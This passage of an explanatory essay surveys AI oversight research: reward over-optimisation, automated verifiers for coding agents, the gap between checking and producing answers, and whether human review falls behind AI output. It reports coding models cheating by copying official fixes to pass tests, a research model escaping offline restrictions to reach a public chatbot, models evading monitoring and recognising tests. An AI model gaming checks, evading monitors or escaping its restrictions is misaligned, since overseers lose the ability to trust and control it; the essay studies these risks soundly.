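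| Weak grader with updated rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on the expert's written feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Training on the weak grader alone led to over-optimisation within a few hundred steps. Even the 8 and 39 percent figures depended on the expert, because the researchers had it review samples every 50 to 100 steps and kept the version from just before the expert's scores began to fall.

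For the second method, the expert model wrote rubrics based on ten of its own reviews. The researchers generated many rubrics, kept the three that agreed best with the expert and updated them after each round of training. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. For Haiku 4.5, the rubrics did no better than the original instructions. The researchers used most of the expert reviews to choose between rubrics and detect over-optimisation, which left few for teaching the grader.

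Retraining changed the grader's parameters instead of its instructions. The grader learned to reproduce the expert's full reviews, including both scores and written comments, first on thousands of outputs from the starting model and then on fresh outputs every few hundred steps. Training against a grader that had learned from the same number of scores without the comments led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. Comments without scores worked as well as full reviews, which fits the earlier point that text can carry far more information than a rating.

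The rubric method used about 3,000 reviews for the stories, 50 times fewer than the roughly 150,000 needed for direct training. A threefold saving would still leave about 50,000 reviews, which would take five people about a year at ten minutes per review. The "100 percent" is measured against a baseline whose training the researchers stopped by hand, because longer training on the expert's scores made the outputs too much alike.

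Using a model in place of the expert leaves several features of human experts untested. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by only 4 to 5 points out of 100, whereas the human experts in *EuroExec* often disagreed about which of two answers was better, and a grader that learns from several people has to reconcile their standards. People also tire, and may write two sentences where Opus wrote a detailed critique. A language model may imitate another model's reasoning more easily than a person's, especially when both come from the same developer, as Haiku and Opus do. Because the experiment treats the stand-in's score as the truth, it cannot detect any mistake the expert makes.

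### Four verifiers for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team on rewards in the training of commercial models, judges a training signal by three criteria. Scalability is whether the signal is cheap enough to produce in the quantities training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects. Robustness is whether it stays faithful under unusual inputs and under pressure from an improving model. In the team's view, most signals meet only two of the criteria. Tests scale and are fairly robust but cover little of the intent; judge models scale and are faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them; and expert review does not scale.

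The team tried a different verifier for each of four kinds of programming work:

| Verifier | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests plus a monitor for cheating | Repairing existing software | Passes without detected cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Judge that operates the page in a browser | Building web pages | Score on a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Users' replies during real work | Everyday programming help | Success on an internal benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1% |
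| Agent that inspects and tests the code | Building whole projects | Picked the best of up to four versions 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9% |

In the first setting, some models looked up the official fix online or in the project's records. These attempts made up only 4.3 percent of one training set, but 72 percent of them passed the tests, compared with 60 percent of all attempts. The monitor reads the record of each attempt and penalises suspicious steps. Without it, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of honest passes dropped sharply.

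Training with penalties from a monitor cut passes with detected cheating from 28.6 to 0.6 percent. Total passes fell from about 69 to 61 percent, so part of the original success was cheating. But the same monitor detected the cheating, and a model that had learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses would produce the same figures. An independent review of the successful attempts would be a stronger test.

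Judges that saw only code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so models wrote more of it. The browser-based judge, which clicked through the page, did not have this weakness.

Users gave plenty of feedback, but much more of it was negative than positive. A judge model classed users' messages from about 126,000 working sessions, excluding the opening requests, as 76.6 percent neutral, 20 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. Satisfied users mostly moved on to their next request. Training that pushed the model away from behaviour users had rejected worked better than training that only gave that behaviour less weight.

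For whole projects, the team improved the evaluating agent by rewriting its instructions, for instance to make it run the code instead of just reading it. But a fifth version of the instructions, with even more detailed rules, reduced the agent's accuracy to 59.6 percent.

From these cases the Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a model's capability grows. The model can learn to exploit a reward, or pass so often that the reward stops providing useful information. The experiments support the claim for the rewards the team used but do not prove it for every reward. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding how any given program will behave. The theorem still allows a proof checker to confirm that a particular function meets its specification, however capable the model that wrote it.

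### Stale labels and repeated rounds

Labels become outdated because they describe answers that the model used to write. In the invoice example, 1,000 checks on the starting model would turn up about 10 faulty rewrites, which may be too few for a reward model to learn from. When developers select the highest-scoring of 100 fixes, about 63 percent of the selected fixes are faulty rewrites. The old labels are still correct, but they include few examples of the mistake that now matters. Checking 1,000 of the selected fixes would turn up about 630.

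Ye and Benton tested this by restarting the story training from the beginning with graders from different rounds. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting model's stories, but after several hundred steps, those from later rounds agreed with the expert more. Training recovered the full gap with graders from the second and third rounds, but not with the first grader, which had learned only from the starting model's stories.

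Perhaps, then, developers only need to keep checking in rounds. Meta collected fresh comparisons in this way for Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the Qwen Team updates its monitor after each stretch of training by having an AI reviewer look for new tricks. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of the benefit. If developers split a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

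R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Doubling the number of rounds adds β × *d* × 0.69, whether from one to two or from 50 to 100. Each extra round therefore helps less than the one before, but still needs another set of labels. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Ye and Benton's rubric updates suggest that these values may change, since later rounds added almost nothing. Wahi likewise found that rewriting a judge's instructions over six rounds stopped improving its agreement with the reference ratings.

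Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so developers need enough fresh checks during each round to notice the decline early.

Retraining on written feedback shows that developers can overcome these problems of cost and method when the checkers' verdicts are right. New rounds of training don't help if the checkers make the same mistake each time. If the people checking invoice fixes read the explanation but don't recalculate the total, they approve faulty rewrites, and training on those approvals reinforces the next reward model's tendency to score such rewrites highly.

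Wen and colleagues' programming task shows how that could get worse from round to round. The students approved 30 percent of the wrong programs before the model's training and 48 percent afterwards. If they had then labelled the data for another round, they would have marked nearly half of those wrong programs as correct. The shortened inputs make the exact figures doubtful, but the risk exists wherever training makes errors harder to see. Repeated rounds keep a check up to date only if the people or programs checking can still recognise the improved model's wrong answers.

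## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

Many plans for overseeing AI assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it, because people often judge work they couldn't have done themselves. "Easier" can mean that the check is more reliable than the work being checked, or only that it takes less effort.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap by how much a checker improves a model's answers. Let J(*f*) be the average quality of the answers that a model *f* writes. A checker *g*, which may be the same model, scores each answer, and the researchers give more weight to answers with higher scores. In the simplest version, they keep the answers that pass a threshold and discard the rest. The gap is

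gap(f, g) = J(f after weighting by g's scores) − J(f)

Suppose a model fixes the invoice bug correctly half the time, and a checker approves 90 percent of the correct fixes and 40 percent of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 fixes, it approves 450 correct and 200 faulty ones. About 69 percent of the approved fixes are correct, compared with 50 percent of all fixes, so the gap is 19 percentage points. A checker that approved everything would have a gap of zero.

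The gap also shrinks when the model makes fewer mistakes. If 90 percent of the fixes are correct and the checker has the same error rates, the gap is only 5 points. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. In this example, the relative gap rises from 38 to 53 percent. But a better model's remaining mistakes may be subtler. If the checker approves 80 percent of the faulty fixes, the gap falls to 1 point and the relative gap to 10 percent.

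Song and colleagues found this pattern when they paired models of different sizes. A stronger checker increased the gap, and a stronger generator reduced it because its errors were harder to detect. When they repeatedly trained models on their own approved answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size.

### Short certificates

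The belief that checking an answer is easier than producing it draws heavily on computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates, pieces of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Cook's *The Importance of the P versus NP Question* sets out the problem of whether the two classes are the same.

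Most researchers expect that checking an answer can be easier than producing it (P ≠ NP), but no one has proved it. In November 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a warm-up to P ≠ NP. A month earlier, models from the same companies had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. That hypothesis held that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). So finding some solutions takes less computation than many researchers had assumed.

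Even if P and NP differ, the intuition covers only claims that have short certificates. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data could add up the distances and confirm its length. Proving that no shorter route existed took another 14 months, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

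Software has the same asymmetry. One wrong invoice proves that a patch to billing software is faulty, but there is usually no short proof that a patch will never produce one.

The difficulty of checking also depends on what the producer hands over. Someone who multiplies two large prime numbers knows that the product has exactly two prime factors. Someone who sees only the product has to factor it to check this, which is far harder than multiplying. If the producer also supplies the primes, the check is easy.

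### A sudoku

A person checks a completed sudoku by confirming that the original clues are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. This takes a few minutes by hand, and a program does it almost instantly. The check will find any mistake in the solution, but it doesn't show that the puzzle has only one solution.

Sudoku is a standard example of a task that is easy to check, and Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses it in this way. But complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, not whether a particular model can do it. Song and colleagues gave language models 288 small puzzles, four squares by four, and had each model check its own solutions. These are the results for the Qwen-2 family:

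| Parameters | Correct solutions | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but did not improve the others'. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen mathematics being checked during pretraining but not sudoku. These models are now old and far less capable than today's leading ones, but the result shows that a check can be simple in theory and still too hard for a particular checker.

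### A formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Checking it requires the proof, the program and a formal statement of the theorem. Even very long proofs can be checked this way. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 600 days to read it. The proof was checked in under 48 hours, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page.

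A bug in the checking program could let an error through, but using several independent programs reduces that risk. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independent programs accepted Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP.

A more important limit is that the program checks the formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant to prove. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* raises this point about the same proof, which is about 73,000 lines long. A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions. In the invoice example, a proof that the total never exceeds the list price would be valid even if the software applied the discount twice.

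A correct proof may also fail to explain anything. In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page AI proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

### A code change in a large repository

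Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but is quick to check. Checking is quick for the features a visitor can see, but clicking through the invoice page wouldn't reveal a security hole or a patch that breaks the monthly accounts.

To find such problems, a reviewer needs the changed lines, the rest of the software, a way to run it and some idea of what the developer intended. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built an automated reviewer for this work. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. It found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms once it could search the whole repository and run code, and training it specifically for review improved it further.

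The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Developers edited the code in response to 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written changes. The difference could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at judging AI-written code, or that developers respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

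These figures show how often authors found a comment worth acting on, not how many bugs the reviewer missed. The 64 percent of AI-written changes without comments may include both correct code and code with undetected errors. OpenAI also chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI wants it to comment only when the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking the comment and the harm if the comment is wrong.

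In a separate test, the researchers varied how many tokens the newer reviewer could use to look for bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. With a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, it still found a large share of the serious known bugs. Using more tokens mostly reduced false alarms. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on AI-written code also fell faster when it had fewer tokens.

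Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only problems people had already identified. If the reviewer finds something new, the test can't show whether it is right. The test may also overstate the reviewer's ability, because an earlier model of the same kind found the bugs. The results are good evidence that finding many bugs takes less work than writing the code, but they don't show that a change is correct when the reviewer has no comments on it.

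Confirming a comment can also be hard. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described taking an hour to discover that a comment that had looked wrong was right. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to judge comments struggled with code they didn't maintain.

Tests help with some of this, but *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that they don't always reduce the work of checking. They may also be unavailable or incomplete. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the correct program from a short list without running any of them. In the hardest lists, every faulty program passed at least 70 percent of the tests. Training the models to reason at length before answering helped most on these lists. Nearly correct programs are probably the most relevant case for frontier models, whose obvious mistakes are becoming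 rarer.

Checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, but *The Verification Horizon* claims that this is reversing for coding agents. OpenAI's results suggest a narrower conclusion, because a particular bug can still be easy to find even when it is hard to confirm that the code does everything its users want.

### A literature review

A model can write a research review with 100 citations in minutes, for example on whether smaller classes help pupils learn. The checker needs the cited papers, a way to search for others and enough knowledge of the field to judge them. Looking up each citation and confirming that the paper supports the sentence citing it might take ten minutes, or about 17 hours for all 100.

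In those 17 hours, a checker would catch invented papers and misreported results, but not important studies that the review leaves out. To be confident that nothing is missing, the checker has to repeat the search, which is much of the work of writing a review. As with the Swedish route, the checker can easily verify each item in the answer, but not the claim about everything outside it. If someone names a missing study, though, the checker can confirm the omission quickly.

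A review can also cite the right papers and weigh them badly, for instance by giving a small, poorly designed study as much space as a large trial. Noticing this requires judgement about the whole field, and experts may disagree.

### A ten-year policy forecast

A checker has even less to work with if a model predicts that a new carbon tax will cut a country's emissions by 20 percent in ten years. They can check the arithmetic, sources and assumptions in a few days, but that won't settle whether the forecast is right, because the decisive evidence won't be available for ten years.

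Even then, the outcome may not settle the question. Emissions could fall by 20 percent because of a recession, so the checker also needs a good estimate of what would have happened without the tax. And if the model gave the forecast a 70 percent chance, a single failure doesn't show that the probability was wrong. Estimating the success rate of such forecasts to within 10 points would take about 80 independent ones. By the time the results came in, developers would have replaced the model many times.

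### Recognising a fact

Song and colleagues found almost no gap between models' ability to produce answers and their ability to check them on 3,610 trivia questions, although picking out a name is usually easier than recalling it. The largest Qwen-2 model they tested answered 41 percent correctly, and checking its own answers improved this by less than a percentage point. They suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little.

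In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) examined how the gap develops as a model learns. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they asked the models either to supply the answer or to say whether a proposed answer was correct.

At first the models could neither recognise the facts nor produce them. They learned to recognise them first, which opened a gap between the two abilities. With enough further training, both abilities improved and the gap usually closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the original facts much faster than the ability to recognise them, so the gap reopened or widened.

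Leading closed models showed the same sequence when the researchers asked them about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, topics that the web covers to very different degrees. For basketball games around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted correct scores 80 percent of the time and rejected wrong ones 88 percent of the time. If two people proposed different scores and one was right, the model would accept only the right one about 70 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.88). More reasoning did not close the gap between producing a score and checking one.

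Davidson and colleagues think that Song and colleagues found no gap because their models had already seen the trivia facts often enough. That can't fully explain the result for a model that gets 59 percent of the answers wrong. The tests also differed, because Song's models judged their own answers, while Davidson's mostly judged answers that someone else proposed. A model may find its own wrong guess especially plausible.

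A model that is better at recognising facts than producing them can also accept outdated ones. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact, then retrained them on a changed version. The models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A judge model with this weakness could approve last year's tax rate after the rate had changed.

### When producing outpaces checking

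Davidson and colleagues also discuss *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which presents evidence in the opposite direction. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing an answer but worse at choosing the right one from a list. GPT-4 picked the correct summary of an article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

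West and colleagues compared models with people rather than comparing a model's answers before and after checking, so their result isn't a negative gap in Song and colleagues' sense. The models are also long out of date. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model that writes well also judges well, especially when the wrong answers are close to the right one.

In creative writing, a model can be better at judging stories than at writing them and still lose the benefit of that gap in training. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had models write several stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs and choose the best. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

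Training against a fixed list of criteria then raised the score almost to its maximum without consistently improving the stories. Motwani and colleagues did better by comparing stories in pairs and adding a new criterion every 100 steps, which kept the 4-billion-parameter model improving for more than 1,000 steps. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5 percent of the time, so the improvement wasn't limited to another model's scores.

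### Large, small or reversed

The size of the gap depends on the exact claim as much as on the kind of task. In the table below, "reversed" means a reliable check takes more work or time than producing the answer. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, because no study has measured all these claims on one scale.

| Claim | Gap | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The grid solves the sudoku, or the proof establishes its formal statement | Large | A program can check every step |
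| The code contains this particular bug | Usually large | One failing example can prove it |
| The code does everything its users need | Small or reversed | The checker must consider every use and work out what people intended |
| This fact is correct | Small for models relying on memory, larger for half-learned facts | Recognition comes before recall, but both depend on training |
| This story is better than that one | Moderate | Models can rank stories, but training can exploit a fixed judge |
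| The literature review leaves out nothing important | Small, and reversed when a model writes it in minutes | The checker has to repeat the search |
| The policy will have the predicted effect | Reversed | The evidence arrives years later and may still be ambiguous |

A model can make some of these checks easier by supplying evidence with its answer, such as a failing test for a bug or a page number for each citation. But it can't supply evidence today that confirms a forecast of emissions in ten years.

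## The argument that oversight falls behind capability

A ten-year wait for a verdict is extreme, but checks can also fall behind everyday work. This can happen in three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A volume lag occurs when a model produces more than reviewers can read. Suppose AI tools write 50 patches a day for the online shop and its engineers have time to read 20. The engineers could judge any one of the 50, but 30 go into use unread. Hiring more engineers would solve this.

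A difficulty lag occurs when reviewers lack the skill to judge the output. If a patch changes how a shop encrypts card numbers and nobody there knows cryptography, adding ten engineers with the same training won't help check it.

Oversight lags when a correct verdict arrives too late. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around the restrictions that kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The alert was correct, but the model had already used the chatbot by then.

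The argument that oversight falls behind capability draws on all three lags:

1. Models' output grows faster than the supply of trusted review.
2. As the output gets harder, fewer people can judge it.
3. Developers therefore have to rely on good behaviour carrying over from checked outputs to unchecked ones.
4. Nothing guarantees that it will.

If all four claims are true, developers know less about the quality of a model's work as the model improves. Someone could accept the first two claims but reject the conclusion, for instance because they expect good behaviour to carry over.

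### Output against review time

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer merged into its software. Ten months later the developers had met the goal, with the average per developer rising from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

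The total number of changes more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The kind of review also changed:

| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
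| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before because the total grew so much, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The share of code changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI tools, with no limit on spending, so its growth in output is closer to an upper bound than to an average.

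Evidence from other software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before AI agents arrived. The rate for AI changes was typically about 8 points lower, but the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that 79 percent of the merged changes people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their author. Contributors who owned none of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

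Scientific publishing is under similar pressure. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each author to two new submissions a month, though it did not limit how many people could submit. A year earlier its computer science section had stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. The Decoder explained that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth checks and relies on outside reviewers to filter papers.

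### When load overtakes capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turns the volume problem into a formula. If V outputs arrive in a period, each needs L hours of review and the reviewers have C hours available, then proper review is possible only when

V × L ≤ C

Suppose the load, V × L, grows by a fraction *g* each year, and capacity starts at *s* times the load and stays constant. The load overtakes capacity after

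t = ln s / ln(1 + g) years

Naito proves that a load growing at any constant percentage rate eventually overtakes capacity that grows by a fixed amount each year. If an institution has twice the capacity it needs and its load grows 30 percent a year, the load will exceed its capacity in 2.6 years. Adding a tenth of the original capacity each year extends this to about 3.9 years. Doubling the original staff, with no further hiring, adds only another 2.6 years to the original 2.6.

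The result depends on that last condition. If capacity also grows by a percentage each year, the load overtakes it only when the load's rate is higher. Hiring rarely grows that way for long, but software can. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with an automated review more than quadrupled within the study period. Naito replies that someone has to verify an automated checker as well, and that a person who approves work by relying on the checker is certifying something nobody has read. The evidence for the first claim is therefore strong if "trusted review" means review by people, but if automated review counts, the claim depends on how trustworthy the automated reviewers are.

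Naito also restricts the theory to fields where errors do serious harm, no mechanical check exists, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone can submit. Patent offices and courts qualify, but a hospital that uses AI to read its own patients' scans does not, because the number of patients limits the number of scans.

### How long people take, and what they miss

Per-item review time, L, is harder to measure than volume. The closest controlled evidence comes from the research group METR (2026), which tested whether AI saves developers time when they must also read and correct its work. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

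By contrast, in a second experiment that began that August, ten of the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

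These trials timed whole tasks, so they can't separate the time spent checking from the time spent writing. They suggest that checking and correcting probably no longer cancels out the benefit of AI for experienced people working on code they know. Data from He and colleagues come closer to measuring review alone. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also drew about 9 percent more comments, but no more rounds of revision. The comparison isn't randomised, and developers may have used AI for more complicated changes.

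AI speeds up work more than it increases the work's value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that their speed had increased by a median of three times, but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who know how unreliable such estimates have been, gave the lowest figures for value of any group. If output grows in proportion to speed, reviewers have to read more for each unit of useful work.

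When reviewers have less time per item, they let more through. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

As models improve, reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining errors, because people check less carefully when most of the work they inspect is correct. Suppose engineers review 1,000 patches, of which 5 percent are faulty, and catch 80 percent of the faulty ones, missing 10. Later, a better model writes 10,000 patches, of which only 1 percent are faulty. The engineers, now used to good work, catch half of the faulty patches and miss 50.

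Each patch is now half as likely to contain an undetected fault, but the total number of undetected faults has risen fivefold. The lower rate may matter more for a typical invoice, but the total matters more for errors that could each cause a disaster, as Naito argues. The number of faults the engineers know about has barely changed, so their records would show little sign of a problem. A flat rate of undone changes, like the one He and colleagues found, is also less reassuring because developers undo only the mistakes they notice.

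### Whether harder work needs scarcer reviewers

The experts who graded business answers for *EuroExec* took about 50 minutes per answer, and few people could have replaced them. Checking software is also becoming more demanding. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes merged into the public code for OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated these times, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even if reviewing code took only a third as long as writing it without AI, reviewing one such day's work would take a full working day.

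He and colleagues also cite research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI output was still found mainly among experienced developers. Other research they cite suggests that relying heavily on AI can erode the skills needed to check its output. If that effect is large, the number of good reviewers could fall as the need for them grows.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues instead that oversight is difficult mostly because of the resources it takes. On this view, people could eventually understand almost any single action of the first highly consequential AI systems if they spent long enough on it, but they can't spend that long on every action. A developer therefore has to decide how much to spend on overseeing each action, which determines how subtle a flaw reviewers can find.

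Suppose 100 reviewers, each working eight hours a day, must check 10,000 code changes a day. They have 4.8 minutes for each change. If a hidden security hole takes 30 minutes to find, they can skim every change and miss all such holes, or check 1,600 changes thoroughly and leave 84 percent unread. If output doubles, the thorough checks cover only 8 percent of changes, which halves the chance of finding any given hole even though the changes are no harder to understand.

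This view makes the problem easier in one respect, because developers need only enough good expert verdicts to train and test the model. If larger models learn more from each label, developers might do best to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. The essay presents this as an open research question, and the savings from written expert feedback described earlier are encouraging. But even cheap labels may arrive too late. The essay distinguishes throughput, the number of verdicts a budget can buy, from latency, the delay before each one. Slow verdicts leave agents waiting for approval and make it harder to train a model on its latest behaviour.

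The quantity view seems right about most of today's work. An engineer with a week to spare could settle almost any doubt about an invoice patch. The view is weaker when an adequate check would cost nearly the project's whole budget, because "too expensive" then means "impossible", as the essay acknowledges. Money also can't produce evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as a country's emissions in ten years. The second claim therefore holds in a modified form, which is that harder work needs scarcer or more expensive review but rarely makes review impossible.

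### Relying on behaviour nobody has checked

People can check only a tiny share of outputs, so the third claim follows almost automatically unless something else checks the rest. Developers have automated monitors that examine far more work than people could. But a monitor is reliable on new cases only if its accuracy carries over from its test cases. Developers who use automated checking therefore still rely on generalisation, but by the monitor rather than the model.

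The fourth claim, that nothing guarantees this generalisation, is easy to defend because generalisation could work nearly every time and still not be guaranteed. The practical disagreement is about whether it works well enough and whether it will continue to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined part of this question by interviewing 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. The resulting report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), covers auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing methods largely work well on today's systems, but they depend on features of those systems that may disappear.

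Models often reason in text that people can read, which gives monitors far more evidence than the final answer does. Future designs might move this reasoning into the model's internal state, where people could not read it directly. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour, so a good test result can reveal less about how they behave in ordinary use. The report lists more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and considers the possible replacements for current methods too immature to rely on.

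Taylor and colleagues conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. This is a forecast based on published research and expert judgement, not a measured decline. The experts disagreed on important points, including whether hidden reasoning will take over and whether watching a model's actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. In a personal summary, Taylor described present oversight as decent and said developers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad.

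Oversight in this report means detecting unwanted behaviour. Taylor notes that this is a lower standard than scalable oversight, which is about whether supervision can be good enough to train superhuman systems. Monitoring could work perfectly by this standard and still miss an honest mistake in an invoice. The report is therefore better evidence about misconduct than about ordinary errors.

The paper recommends that developers keep the most informative sources of evidence out of training, so that they remain independent checks. Over-optimisation is a good reason to do this, since training against a score can make the score less trustworthy. The paper also recommends tracking the properties that oversight depends on, because otherwise some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

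Signs of the pressure they describe have already appeared. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra outperformed earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Past human supervision and still improving

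The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts much of the argument about human review but rejects the expected result. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he writes that AI has arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could keep it safe, yet alignment, the degree to which models act as people intend, has continued to improve. More capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written rules for their behaviour.

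Barak had thought it was also possible that training on human feedback would stop producing gains and alignment would stop improving. That hasn't happened, and Barak thinks this is partly because current models show little sign of scheming or colluding with each other, so developers can use some models to monitor others. If models did start to scheme, their awareness of their situation would make it hard even to measure alignment.

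Barak thinks alignment is improving, but too slowly for the rising stakes. He considers dishonesty and the exploitation of flawed rewards still unsolved, and he doubts that AI can solve alignment without many rounds of experiments.

Barak calls the graphs fake in the title. They illustrate his intuitions, so they can't show how fast either trend is moving. But his position reveals a gap in the argument. The first two claims are about how much people can check, while the conclusion is about how well developers oversee the model. Human review can shrink without a matching loss of control if the model behaves well without constant checking, or if reliable automated monitors do the checking instead.

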